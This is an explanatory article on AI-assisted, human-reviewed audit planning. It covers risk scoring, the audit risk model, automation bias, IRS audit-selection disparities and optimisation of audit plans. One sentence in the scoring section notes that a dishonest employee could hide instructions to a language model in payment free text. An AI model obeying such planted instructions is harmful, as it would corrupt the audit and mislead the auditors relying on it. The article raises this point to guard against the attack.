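# Human-in-the-loop audit planning: risk analysis, decision support and monitoring dashboards

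## Audit planning and the role of the human reviewer

An audit is an independent examination of a person's or an organisation's accounts, operations or compliance with rules. It ends in a report to people who need to rely on these things but cannot inspect them themselves. Audit planning means deciding beforehand what to examine, when, in how much depth and for how many hours. Auditors increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) in planning to score risks, propose which audits to do and draft the first assessment.

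In human-in-the-loop audit planning, auditors use AI tools but make the decisions themselves. The approach combines a risk analysis, decision-support software that turns the analysis into a proposed plan and shows the basis for it, and dashboards that track how well the tool and its reviewers perform. Its purpose is to keep auditors checking what the AI produces, because a reviewer who approves every proposal by habit contributes little.

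### Kinds of audit

An external auditor, usually an accounting firm, examines a company's annual financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to change readers' decisions. Internal auditors work for the organisation they audit, report to its board, and can examine anything from payroll to cybersecurity. Public-sector auditors examine government bodies. At national level, a supreme audit institution, such as the UK's National Audit Office, does this work and also checks whether programmes followed the law and gave the public value for money. Tax auditors work for a revenue authority and check whether taxpayers, who did not request the audit and may benefit if it fails, declared and paid the right amount.

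For planning, what matters most is what the auditor chooses among and who pays when the choice is bad.

| Kind of audit | What the planner chooses among | Who bears the cost of a missed problem |
|---|---|---|
| External | Accounts, locations and types of transaction within one client | Investors and lenders |
| Internal | Departments, processes, systems and suppliers of one organisation | The organisation and its owners |
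| Public-sector | Ministries, agencies and programmes | Taxpayers and users of public services |
| Tax | Taxpayers and their returns | The treasury, and taxpayers who paid in full |

Unnecessary audits also do harm, and they harm some people more than others. An internal audit team that picks a department with no problems loses a few weeks, while a taxpayer with a correct return may pay an adviser and spend months under suspicion.

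No auditor in these fields has time to examine every record, and the time available may be shrinking. The Journal of Accountancy's *Audit report card* reports that 18% of 373 internal auditors in a North American survey said their staff had shrunk in 2025, compared with 11% for 2024 and 19% for 2009, during the financial crisis.

AI eases this limit but does not remove it. Software can test every transaction where a person would have drawn a sample. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*, by Du, reports that public auditors stressed this gain at the world congress of supreme audit institutions. Kenya's audit office told the congress about a pilot that reviews the financial statements of more than 9,000 entities. Tasks that used to take between half an hour and several days now take three to five seconds. But a full run of tests produces flags (items the tool marks for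 human attention), and someone must then ask for the contract, telephone the supplier and judge whether the explanation is credible. If 5% of 9,000 entities drew a flag and each flag took one day to resolve, the follow-up would take 450 days, or about two years for one auditor. Auditors would then be short of time for follow-up rather than testing, so the office would still have to choose which flags to pursue.

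### The audit universe and the audit plan

An auditable unit is anything an auditor can select for an audit, such as a department, a process, a supplier, a taxpayer or an AI system. The audit universe is the full list of these units, and the audit plan specifies which of them to audit, when, how deeply and with how many hours.

One traditional way to plan audits is rotation, in which auditors visit every unit every three or four years regardless of its condition. Risk-based planning assigns more hours to units where a problem is more likely or would cost more. The planner needs a risk score for each unit, a number that ranks or estimates the likelihood and cost of a problem there. The law usually requires certain audits every year, so planners use the scores only to allocate the remaining hours.

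The reviewer should check the audit universe for missing entries before looking at the scores. No scoring method can rank a system that nobody has entered, such as a chatbot that a department bought on a manager's credit card.

### How widely auditors use AI for planning

Planning is among the most common uses of AI in internal audit. In the last quarter of 2025, the Internal Audit Foundation, part of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), and the software company AuditBoard surveyed 373 senior audit leaders in North America. The IIA (2026) reported that 35% used AI extensively in audit planning and another 33% used it occasionally. The shares were 25% and 39% for risk assessment, and 19% and 39% for fieldwork.

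Figures from later in 2026 show higher overall use. In September, Gartner (2026), a business research company, reported that 93% of audit leaders made some use of AI. In January, Gartner (2026) had reported that 83% of audit functions were "piloting or using AI". Because the wording differs, the two figures are at best a rough guide to growth.

The September figure of 93% comes from a webinar poll of 161 chief audit executives in May. As Gibson reported in *Audit functions use AI, but many lack a formal strategy* (2026), only 38% had an AI strategy, and only 15% of audit functions had defined, organised uses for the technology. About half described individual, ad hoc use, and 54% of the executives had not started to measure their return on the investment. An August release from Gartner (2026) gives the same 93% and 38% but a sample of 743 audit professionals, and neither release explains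 the difference. The August release adds that 30% used AI for audit testing and 12% for quality assurance reviews. People who attend a webinar about AI in audit are unlikely to be typical of the profession. The safest reading of the 93% is that nearly every audit function Gartner reached had at least one person using AI in some way.

In a Wolters Kluwer survey published late in the year, 38.2% of internal auditors chose planning and risk assessment as the area where AI could create the most value for their teams (O'Bannon, *Internal Auditors Eye Broader AI Use*, 2026). Optro's *Internal Audit's Evolution from Watchdog to Strategic Partner Reaches an AI Crossroads* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that 56% of internal audit teams regard lagging on AI as their top strategic risk. Both companies are software vendors that benefit when auditors feel they are behind.

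Public-sector figures mostly measure plans to use AI. Egypt's supreme audit institution surveyed more than 60 of its counterparts for the congress, and Du reports that 90% were planning to introduce AI into their audits and 87% saw clear advantages for risk assessment. Evidence of actual use comes from individual cases. The UK's National Audit Office applies machine learning to fraud risk, and India's audit institution has searched procurement data for signs of collusion. None of these surveys covers tax authorities or sets out to measure adoption among external audit firms, so the adoption figures describe internal audit far better than the rest of the field.

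### The audit risk model

External auditors have a standard formula for how the risks in an audit combine, and it gives a way to calculate what a wrong AI assessment costs:

AR = IR × CR × DR

Audit risk (AR) is the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated financial statements, which in practice means calling them sound.

Inherent risk (IR) is the risk that a material misstatement would arise if there were no safeguards. A business that takes cash has a higher inherent risk than one that takes cheques.

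Control risk (CR) is the risk that the organisation's own controls fail to prevent the misstatement, or to detect and correct it. It rises, for example, when the same employee can approve and send a payment.

Detection risk (DR) is the risk that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that got past the controls. The sample may contain no misstated items, or the auditor may examine a misstated item and fail to recognise the error.

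Inherent risk and control risk belong to the client, and the auditor can only assess them. Detection risk is the part the auditor controls, by doing more work or less. So the auditor sets a target for audit risk, assesses the two client risks and solves for the detection risk the audit can tolerate. With a target of 5%, an inherent risk of 80% and a control risk of 50%:

DR = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.50) = 0.125

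The procedures may miss one material misstatement in eight. Now suppose that an AI tool has read the client's control documents and wrongly put control risk at 25%, and that the auditor accepts the figure:

DR = 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.25) = 0.25

The auditor plans for a detection risk of 25%, but control risk is actually still 50%, so true audit risk is 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.25 = 0.10, twice the target. True audit risk equals the target multiplied by the ratio of true to assumed control risk, so assuming half the true control risk doubles audit risk, whatever the client's inherent risk.

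Suppose the auditor tests invoices at random, recognises every bad one, and would regard the accounts as materially misstated if 5% of the invoices were wrong. A sample of 41 invoices then keeps detection risk within 12.5%, and a sample of 28 keeps it within 25%, so the tool's mistake has removed 13 invoices from the test. The reduction in work looks harmless, and nothing in the finished file shows the mistake, because the arithmetic is correct and the 28 invoices may well have contained no errors.

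Overestimating control risk is a less serious error. If the tool put control risk at 100%, the auditor would test 55 invoices, and true audit risk would fall to 2.5%. The client might complain about the extra work, which could lead someone to recheck the estimate. An estimate that is too low produces a shorter audit and no complaints, so a reviewer has more reason to question low scores than high ones, although most people pay more attention to the high ones.

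The model looks more precise than it is, because auditors seldom have measured percentages for inherent and control risk, and many work with grades such as low, medium and high. The 5% also applies only before testing starts. In the example, 60% of such clients would have no material misstatement left after their own controls had worked, and another 5% would have one that the auditor missed. If the tests find nothing, the chance that a misstatement remains is therefore 5 in 65, or nearly 8%. With the tool's mistake, it is 10 in 70, or about 14%.

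The same reasoning applies to choosing which units to audit. A unit that the planner leaves out gets no audit procedures, so its detection risk is 100%. With the client risks from the example, the chance of an undetected problem there is 40%. A low score only reduces testing in an external audit, but in an internal, public-sector or tax audit it can mean that the unit isn't visited.

### What the reviewer is there to do

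Somebody therefore has to be able to catch the wrong 25%. The UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, defines a human in the loop in its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) as a person who "directs, authorises or reviews the system's actions or outputs at runtime". The words "at runtime" exclude a developer who tests the tool before release and a committee that reads a report on it once a year.

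How often the auditor steps in depends on the system. With a tool that answers one request at a time, the auditor prompts each action and can review each answer. An agentic system pursues a goal over many steps with some autonomy, so the auditor may set the goal and then review the work only at control points, which are fixed steps where work stops until a human reviews it. An auditor who disagrees with the system's recommendation can depart from it, which is called an override.

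This definition specifies the reviewer's place in the process but not how carefully they must review, so someone who clicks "approve" after four seconds meets it. Auditing already has a term for the missing requirement, professional scepticism, which is the auditor's duty to keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically. Auditors learn to apply it to what managers tell them. Applying it to an AI tool means treating a control risk of 25% as a claim and asking which documents the tool read, how old they were, and whether anyone has seen the controls in operation.

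Automation bias works against that duty. It is the tendency to rely on an automated tool's output without checking it, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the reviewer acts on a wrong recommendation, like the auditor who accepted the 25%. In an error of omission, the reviewer overlooks a problem because the tool did not flag it, for instance by never opening the file of a supplier with a low score. Errors of omission are harder to guard against in planning because the reviewer never sees most units in the audit universe.

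Reviewers can also err by trusting a tool too little. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine, even when the advice is good. An auditor with this tendency may reject a well-founded proposal in favour of auditing a department that has always felt risky. Researchers have studied auditors' reliance on AI closely in experiments, and their results matter for review design because a warning that corrects too much trust can lead to too little, and vice versa. Counting overrides is not enough to show which tendency reviewers have. If they change only 2% of a tool's proposals, they may have stopped reading them, or the tool may be very good.

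According to Du, Helen Margetts, an Oxford professor who studies government and the internet, warned at the same congress that governments cannot release machine-learning systems that are "85% correct". Organisations often respond to this concern by adding a human reviewer. But the reviewer helps only if they correct some of the wrong 15% without overturning too many correct results. If they approve everything, accuracy stays at 85%, but the organisation believes that someone has checked the results.

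### One case from data to revised score

In an invented example, a state audit office could audit 200 purchasing departments but has enough hours for only 20 a year. Its tool looks for the patterns that India's audit institution has searched for in real procurement data: repeated tender cancellations, bidders who share an internet address, and links between supposedly rival companies.

The tool reads three years of tender records. The roads department cancelled two of its sixty tenders, and its bidders have no visible connection with one another. The department gets a risk score of 46 out of 100, which ranks it 34th. The decision-support software assigns the year's audit hours starting from the top of the ranking, and the proposed plan does not include the roads department.

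The proposal then stops at a control point for human review. The reviewer sees the 20 proposed departments, the 20 ranked next, and the inputs behind each score. She remembers a paving company's complaint that the roads department now extends its old maintenance contracts instead of holding tenders. Extensions create no tender records, so the practice doesn't appear in the data, and a department that avoids competition altogether looks less risky than one that runs tenders badly. She replaces the department ranked 20th with the roads department and records why.

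In fieldwork the auditors find eleven extensions beyond the legal limit, all for one contractor. The office records the result next to the tool's rank and the reviewer's reason, and the dashboard shows the case as an override that found a serious problem. One case proves little, since the reviewer may have been lucky. After two or three years the office can compare how often reviewers' additions and the tool's own choices led to serious findings. It still won't know what an audit would have found in the department that lost its place to roads, because nobody audited it.

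The office can correct the tool sooner. It adds contract extensions to the inputs and reruns the scores. The Roads department's score rises to 78, and the scores of four other departments that nobody had complained about also rise.

Without the risk analysis, the reviewer would have had to choose among 200 departments from memory. The complaint would have led her to roads but not to the other four. With scores but no decision support, the office would have had a ranked spreadsheet that did not account for the hours available, and she would have had no list of near misses to read and no stated basis to disagree with. Without a reviewer at the control point, the software would have left roads out of the plan year after year.

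The dashboard is the easiest part to leave out because the current year's plan looks the same without it. The roads audit would still have taken place, and its findings would have gone into a report about roads. But no one would have compared those findings with the rank of 34, so the tool would have kept scoring contract extensions as a sign of good behaviour. The office also couldn't have distinguished this reviewer from a colleague who approved every proposal without reading it.

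## Scoring the risk of each unit that could be audited

The roads department's score was too low because the tool had no data on contract extensions. Errors can enter a risk score at any stage of its making. An audit team that scores its units goes through six steps:

1. List the auditable units.
2. Decide what the score should predict, and choose risk factors that bear on it.
3. Gather the data and reconcile them.
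4. Calculate the scores.
5. Test the scores against what audits later found.
6. Let auditors correct them.

### From a list of units to corrected scores

Each unit should be small enough for one audit to cover, and no two units should overlap. If the list of units contains both "procurement" and "IT purchasing", one bad laptop contract raises two scores. If thirty sites are grouped into a single unit called "operations", their average score hides a problem at one of them.

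Risk factors are measurable features of a unit, such as a large budget, high staff turnover, new software or earlier findings, that the team expects to accompany problems. Before choosing them, the team has to define what counts as a serious finding. It could be a loss above a fixed sum, a breach of the law or a failed control, and a unit can rank high under one definition and low under another.

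The data usually come from several systems whose records differ. The finance system may list 14 departments and the personnel system 17, and one supplier may appear under three spellings. Auditors match the names, check that the totals agree with the ledger and note which values are missing. Missing values are rarely spread evenly. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, uses records that link parents to children when it checks whether a taxpayer may claim a child, so a truthful claim can look doubtful if the record that would confirm it is blank. According to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general for US tax administration, these records lack the father's identifying number more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for White fathers, even after the IRS filled many gaps.

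To test the scores, the team calculates them from older data and compares them with later findings. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be right, and recall is the share of all problems that the tool flagged. A tool that flags everything has perfect recall, so the team needs to look at both figures together.

Auditors then correct any false or missing inputs and rerun all the scores, as the state audit office did with contract extensions. If they know something relevant that no data field can record, such as a feud between two managers, they can override the score, but they should keep the original on file next to the new one.

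### Four scoring methods

Research on AI in auditing leans towards machine learning. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Audit Workflow* (Anwar and Akeel, 2026) reviewed 100 studies, of which 58 used machine learning and 31 used natural language processing. A team can also score each unit's risk with a spreadsheet.

| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
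| Weighted checklist | Ratings and weights from auditors | A number for ranking | Counts the same risk twice, or keeps old weights |
| Supervised model | Many past audits with known results | A probability of a finding | Repeats the blind spots of past audits |
| Anomaly detection | Many comparable records, no past results | A measure of how unusual each record is | Flags harmless oddities and passes routine fraud |
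| Language model | Documents and written instructions | A rating with an explanation | Changes its answer with the wording, or gives a false reason |

In a weighted checklist, auditors rate each factor, usually from 1 to 5, multiply each rating by a weight and add the results. Suppose payroll gets 4 for budget, 2 for staff turnover and 3 for time since the last audit, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Its score is 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 3.2. Anyone can recompute this by hand, which helps when a department head disputes it. But the score is not a probability, and a unit scoring 3.2 is not necessarily twice as risky as one scoring 1.6. Adding "number of payments" as a factor would count size twice, since units with large budgets also tend to make many payments. Scores built into a system also become outdated. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office, found that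 some risk scores in the IRS's main selection program for refundable tax credits varied by sex and dated from 2001.

A supervised model instead learns the weights from past audits. The European Commission's *Use of artificial intelligence on audit of the EU Funds (AI4Audit)* (2025) describes how Portugal's audit authority for European Union funds tried this on the projects the funds pay for. The developers started with more than 90 features of each project and trained a model on the projects that auditors had already examined. The model then estimated the probability of error for every other project, such as 5% or 76%. Under the older method, a project's chance of being sampled for audit rose with its spending. The new method bases that chance on spending multiplied by the probability of error. In tests, samples could be 38% to 52% smaller and still estimate total error just as precisely.

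The project also added predictive risk, the chance that its predictive model misses an error, to the audit risk model. In its example, predictive risk multiplied by the auditors' detection risk can be at most 30%. If predictive risk is 40%, detection risk can therefore rise to 75%, and the auditors can examine 91% fewer projects. If predictive risk is 30% or lower, the formula requires no audits, and the model's predictive risk was below 30% for both groups of funds. The European Commission document still advises authorities to begin by shrinking samples rather than ending audits. This caution is justified because multiplying the two risks assumes that the model and the auditors miss different errors, but the model was trained on data from auditors. A project with an error that auditors habitually overlook appears in those data as clean, so the model is likely to overlook the error too.

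Many teams lack the data to train a supervised model. An internal audit team that finishes 15 audits a year would need 20 years to collect 300 examples, and the organisation will have changed by then.

Anomaly detection avoids that problem because it needs no past findings. A common algorithm, Isolation Forest, repeatedly splits the records at random and treats a record as unusual if it ends up alone after few splits. It will flag the legitimate purchase of a building, and it may miss a false invoice that arrives every month for the same amount.

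Language models can use material such as minutes, contracts and letters of complaint directly, while the other methods need someone to turn it into numbers first. They can also read the free text attached to a payment, where a dishonest employee could hide instructions to the model.

### A test of language models on ledgers

In *AuditCopilot*, Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues (2025) compared three of these approaches on journal entries, the basic records of a company's bookkeeping. Auditors usually screen these entries with fixed rules that flag known warning signs. The researchers gave each entry to language models as a short structured record, without training them further, and asked them to label it anomalous or normal and explain why. The first test used 5,000 simulated entries, of which 50 were anomalies.

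| Method | Entries flagged | Anomalies caught, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 992 | 50 |
| GPT-5-mini | 516 | 50 |
| Isolation Forest | 219 | 50 |
| Gemma 7B | 118 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 117 | 39 |
| Mistral 8B | 60 | 48 |

If an auditor needs ten minutes for each flag, the fixed rules cost 165 hours and Mistral costs 10, at the price of two missed anomalies. (The paper gives Mistral a precision of 0.90, but that figure seems to average the results for anomalous and normal entries. Of its flags alone, 48 in 60 were right, or 80%.)

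The second test used 5,000 transactions from a real, anonymised ledger, and the ranking of the models changed. Mistral flagged 763 transactions, of which only 295 were anomalies. Gemma 7B did best, with 256 correct flags out of 288, though it missed 73 of the 329 anomalies. Its result depended on two additions to the instructions, summary statistics for the whole ledger and the output of an Isolation Forest. Removing the Isolation Forest output raised Gemma's false alarms from 32 to 1,973. With the statistics removed too, it missed 258 anomalies.

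The real ledger came with no record of actual fraud, so Kadir and colleagues labelled the anomalies with rules like those auditors already use. The second test therefore measures agreement with these rules, which the tool is supposed to improve on. If a model flagged a fraud that no rule covers, the test would count it as an error. The models were also small, and much stronger ones now exist, but testing them against the same labels would have the same problem. The tool scores entries, so an audit planner would still need to turn these into scores for units, for example by adding up the flagged amounts in each department.

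### Probability, loss and multiplied ratings

Whatever method a team uses to make its estimates, it has to combine how likely a problem is with how much it would cost. In this example, an organisation has six units, and losses are in thousands of euros. Expected loss is the probability multiplied by the loss. The last column shows the result when the team uses ratings from 1 to 5 instead.

| Unit | Probability of a serious finding | Loss | Expected loss | Likelihood × impact rating |
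|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 0.30 | 900 | 270 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| Grants | 0.25 | 800 | 200 | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| IT access | 0.40 | 400 | 160 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Treasury | 0.05 | 3,000 | 150 | 1 × 5 = 5 |
| Payroll | 0.10 | 600 | 60 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Travel | 0.50 | 40 | 20 | 5 × 1 = 5 |

Likelihood ratings of 1 to 4 here cover probabilities up to 5%, 15%, 30% and 45%, and impact ratings of 1 to 4 cover losses up to 100, 300, 600 and 1,000. Anything higher gets a 5.

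Treasury ties with travel at 5 points, although its expected loss is 150 and travel's is 20. Payroll even ranks above treasury. The ratings only show order, but multiplying them treats a 5 as five times a 1. Travel is ten times as likely as treasury to have a serious finding, while a treasury loss would be 75 times as large. Changing the rating bands could change which units tie, but ties would remain because the 25 possible pairs of ratings give only 14 different products.

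Treasury's 5% probability is a guess, but a likelihood rating of 1 rests on the same guess and makes it harder to challenge. It is better to write down the probability and the loss, as ranges if necessary.

Expected loss treats a one-in-twenty chance of losing €3 million as equal to a certain loss of €150,000. An organisation that could not survive the larger loss should not treat them as equal, so reviewers need to see the potential loss as well as the expected loss.

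### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often audits produce serious findings. Among all units with a probability near 0.30, about 30% should have a serious finding. The team can't check this on a single unit, such as procurement, because it either has a serious finding or doesn't. Instead, the team has to group many scored units by probability, often using several years of data, and compare the average probability in each group with the share of units that had serious findings.

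A tool can rank units perfectly and still be badly calibrated. If every probability in the table were twice the true figure, the ranking would not change, but payroll's true expected loss would be €30,000 rather than €60,000, so a €50,000 payroll audit would wrongly appear worthwhile.

Uneven errors also change the order. If treasury's true probability is 0.10, its expected loss is 300 and it moves from fourth place to first. Small errors in low probabilities are hard to detect. Suppose auditors examine 20 units like treasury. At a true rate of 5% they should expect one serious finding, but at a true rate of 10% they would still get one or none about 39% of the time.

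### Outcomes that nobody observed

All these tests rely on audit results, and auditors only have results for units they audited. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. If nobody has audited treasury for ten years, its file contains no findings, and a carelessly built data table will show that as a clean history. A model trained on the table gives treasury a low score, the planners leave it out again, and the file stays empty. Ordinary testing won't expose the mistake, because the test cases also come from audited units. Auditing some units at random can supply the missing results, but it takes auditors' time.

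Recorded audit results can also be wrong. When the IRS audits a claim by mail before paying a refund and the taxpayer doesn't respond, the IRS withholds the money and records the audit as having changed the return. GAO reports that in fiscal years 2017 to 2022, the IRS closed between 25% and 36% of audits from the main selection program because the taxpayer didn't respond. The IRS division that runs these audits uses past results to plan new ones.

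Suppose two groups of tax returns both contain errors in 20% of cases. In the first group, every taxpayer responds to the audit, and audits change 20% of the returns. In the second, 30% of taxpayers never respond, for reasons unrelated to whether their returns are correct. Because non-responses are also recorded as changes, the second group's recorded rate is 30% plus one fifth of the remaining 70%, or 44%. The second group looks more than twice as risky as the first, so a planner who trusts the figures will audit more of it.

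IRS officials told GAO that earlier research did not suggest that many of the taxpayers who did not respond were entitled to the credit, though they accepted that some probably were. The officials had also found that Black taxpayers were less likely to respond. GAO recommended calculating the results with and without the nonrespondents.

The IRS may now produce fewer audit results. It has lost nearly a third of its audit staff, Money (2026) reported, and officials quoted in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that staff cuts could leave too little data to update its models.

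### How the choice of target produced unequal tax audits

A model with good data can still select unfairly if it predicts the wrong thing. The best evidence is in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which covers about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 audits that followed. It also uses nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers from 2010 to 2014, which avoid the selective labels problem, to estimate what other selection rules would have found.

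The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They checked these estimates against about 2.5 million matched voter records from North Carolina, in which voters had stated their race. The estimates were close to calibrated, though somewhat low for people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to workers on low and moderate incomes.

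Because each taxpayer's race was uncertain, the researchers calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. In both, *b* is the probability that a taxpayer is Black, and *Y* is 1 if the IRS audited the return and 0 if not. The first method estimates the audit rate of Black taxpayers as a weighted average, Σ*bY* / Σ*b*, and that of other taxpayers in the same way with 1 − *b*. It understates the gap if, among people with the same *b*, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The second method fits a straight line of *Y* against *b* and uses the slope as the estimate of the gap. It overstates the gap if, within each race, people with a higher *b* are audited more often. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

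The estimated gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and others was 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was only about half a percent. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. This is only partly because Black taxpayers claim the Earned Income Tax Credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more than most people. Among claimants alone, the IRS was still 2.9 to 4.4 times as likely to audit a Black taxpayer as a non-Black one.

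Elzayn and colleagues then simulated other ways of selecting the same share of claimants, about 1.45%. One set of rules targeted overclaimed credits, which public documents describe as the aim of the IRS's main program. The other targeted all underreported tax, including tax on hidden business income. For each target, they tried a prediction model and a hypothetical selection with perfect knowledge of every return.

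| How the audits are selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect knowledge | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| All underreported tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| All underreported tax, perfect knowledge | 0.74% | 1.63% |

Changing the target reversed the gap. Overclaimed credits mostly involve children the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. These errors appeared on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of others', possibly because the rules are poorly suited to families with unmarried parents. The credit was also capped at $6,143 in 2014, while there is no cap on how much business income a taxpayer can hide. The claimants who hid the most income were disproportionately not Black, and selecting returns for overclaimed credits tends to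 miss them.

The gap would be 1.08 percentage points with perfect knowledge of overclaimed credits, but errors in the prediction model widened it to 1.75. The IRS algorithm is confidential, so the simulation can't prove what caused the real disparity, although its second row is very close to the first.

Neither target produces equal audit rates, but that is only one possible standard of fairness. IRS officials told TIGTA that taxpayers with similar levels of noncompliance should face similar audit risk. The actual selection did not meet that standard either, because Black claimants had higher audit rates than others at every level of underreported tax.

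The old target led to cheaper audits. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other claimants. Switching targets would raise the share of these expensive audits from 3% to 93%, and the average cost from about $33 to about $345. The average underreporting found would rise from $5,952 to $10,164, which easily covers the extra cost if the IRS can hire more examiners. With a fixed budget, it could do only about a tenth as many audits, and on these averages it would find less in total. Across the whole population, though, expensive audits can pay well. *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an extra dollar spent on auditing the top tenth of earners brings in more than $12, compared with $5 for people below the median income.

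A human reviewer checking cases one at a time would probably not have noticed the disparity, because each selected return would have shown a plausible doubt about a child. The disparity appears only when someone compares audit rates between groups, and the IRS did not record race. Examiners also did not review the selections in the program that supplied about three quarters of the audited credit claims.

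### What the IRS has changed

In September 2023, the IRS (2023) told Congress that its own work had confirmed the general findings and that it had begun to change how it selected cases. It adjusted its use of data on where children live. It also stopped taking a fixed number of cases from a pool that changes during the filing season (U.S. Treasury, 2024) and now selects the most productive cases as returns come in.

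A new scoring model largely replaced the old one for returns processed from 2024. TIGTA also describes trials of two machine learning models. One would replace the existing rules for checking credit claims. The other selects returns with doubtful business expenses, to test the finding that a broader target reduces the disparity. The IRS cut the number of credit audits it started by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, while the same division started more audits of other kinds.

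Fewer credit audits should narrow the gap across all taxpayers, since most of it came from those audits. They won't narrow the gap among claimants unless selection also improves. In May 2025 TIGTA found that the IRS had no results on this yet and had set no measurable goal for reducing the disparity. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its selections every year. By December 2025 it had carried out two of the 16 recommendations in three GAO reports that touched on its use of AI, including the 2024 report on credit audits.

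## Turning risk scores into an audit plan

Risk scores rank the units, but an audit team can't simply work down the list until its hours run out, because audits differ in length, some need an auditor with special skills, and some are possible only at certain times of the year. Hours spent on one audit are also unavailable for others, and a shortage of resources can sharply reduce the number of audits. According to Kiplinger's *Fewer IRS Audits Doesn't Mean It's a Tax Cheat Free-For-All*, scarcer resources helped cut IRS audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more by two thirds in one year, to 2,264 in fiscal year 2026.

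### The basic model

The basic planning model maximises the expected loss that the audits cover, within the hours available. For each unit *i*, *p* is the probability of a serious finding, *L* is the loss, *h* is the number of hours an audit would take, and *x* is 1 if the plan includes the unit and 0 if it does not. *H* is the total number of hours:

maximise Σ *pᵢLᵢxᵢ* subject to Σ *hᵢxᵢ* ≤ *H*

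Hemaida, in *A zero‐one programming model for internal audit planning*, used a model of this type to maximise audit coverage at a local hospital.

Planners then add conditions. If the law requires an audit, they set its *x* to 1. They also limit the hours available for each scarce skill, so that the chosen audits can't need more time from IT specialists, for example, than those specialists have. To schedule the audits, planners can divide the year into periods and give each unit a separate *x* for each period. *Fast and exact audit scheduling optimization* (2020) uses calendars that show when each audit can take place and how many hours each auditor can work each day.

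These conditions can conflict. *Tactical Audit Planning A Survey and Classification of Mathematical Programming Models* warns that a firm with few auditors may struggle to find a schedule that satisfies all of them. The software should then show which conditions conflict, so a person can decide which one to relax.

*H* is less than the total hours employees are paid for. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* (2025) starts from 2,080 hours a year for a full-time employee, then deducts holidays, training, meetings and other time not spent on the plan.

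Suppose the organisation with six units has 1,000 audit hours. Auditing everything would take 1,800.

| Unit | Expected loss (€ thousand) | Audit hours | Expected loss per hour (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | 270 | 500 | 540 |
| Grants | 200 | 400 | 500 |
| IT access | 160 | 300 | 533 |
| Treasury | 150 | 300 | 500 |
| Payroll | 60 | 200 | 300 |
| Travel | 20 | 100 | 200 |

If the team picks units by expected loss, highest first, procurement and grants take 900 hours, and only travel fits into the remaining 100. That plan covers 490 in expected loss. If the team ranks units by expected loss per hour, it picks procurement, IT access and then payroll, which also cover 490. The best plan is grants, IT access and treasury, which covers 510 even though it leaves out procurement, the unit with the highest expected loss.

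Ranking by value per hour would be optimal if auditors could do part of an audit for a proportional part of the benefit, as *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) explains for tax audits. The ranking is also nearly optimal for a tax authority with thousands of small audits. With six large audits, the best plan can depend on the low-value audit that fills the last hours. Six units allow only 64 sets, which a person could check in a spreadsheet, but 45 units allow about 35 trillion.

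### What the software should show the reviewer

A reviewer who sees only the top-ranked plan can't tell how close the alternatives were. The software should list the closest ones and show how the ranking shifts with changes in doubtful inputs, such as treasury's 5% probability, which was a guess.

| Plan | Value with treasury at 5% | Value with treasury at 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, IT access, treasury | 510 | 480 |
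| Procurement, grants, travel | 490 | 490 |
| Procurement, IT access, payroll | 490 | 490 |
| Procurement, treasury, payroll | 480 | 450 |

If the probability is 4%, treasury's expected loss falls from 150 to 120, and the first plan ranks below two others. It drops out of first place at about 4.3%. The team can't realistically find out whether treasury's probability is above or below that, because estimating a 5% probability to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 audits of similar units. The first three plans are therefore practically tied, and the reviewer can choose among them using information that isn't in the model, such as a recent complaint about a supplier.

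The display should also list every high-risk unit that the plan leaves out, with the reason. Procurement is left out because it would use half the hours, and the best plan that includes it has a value 20 lower. The software can calculate this loss in value for any condition an auditor wants to add.

| Change | Best value | Difference from 510 |
|---|---|---|
| Require procurement | 490 | −20 |
| Require procurement and treasury | 480 | −30 |
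| Require payroll | 490 | −20 |
| Require travel | 490 | −20 |
| Require payroll and travel | 440 | −70 |
| Add 100 hours | 580 | +70 |

The payroll and travel conditions cost 20 each on their own but 70 together. Because the separate costs can't simply be added, the software has to solve the whole problem again whenever someone adds a condition. The last row is useful in a budget discussion because it shows that 100 more hours would let the team cover another €70,000 of expected loss.

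### Planning for several goals

Auditors rarely plan for expected loss alone. Directors ask for particular audits, managers want advice on new projects, and the audit committee has its own concerns. Wang, Ferreira and Yan (2023), in *A multi-objective optimization approach for integrated risk-based internal audit planning*, built these preferences into a plan for a car-parts manufacturer headquartered in China. The company had 45 candidate units to audit and 11,550 hours available, 9,600 from six in-house auditors and the rest from outside consultants.

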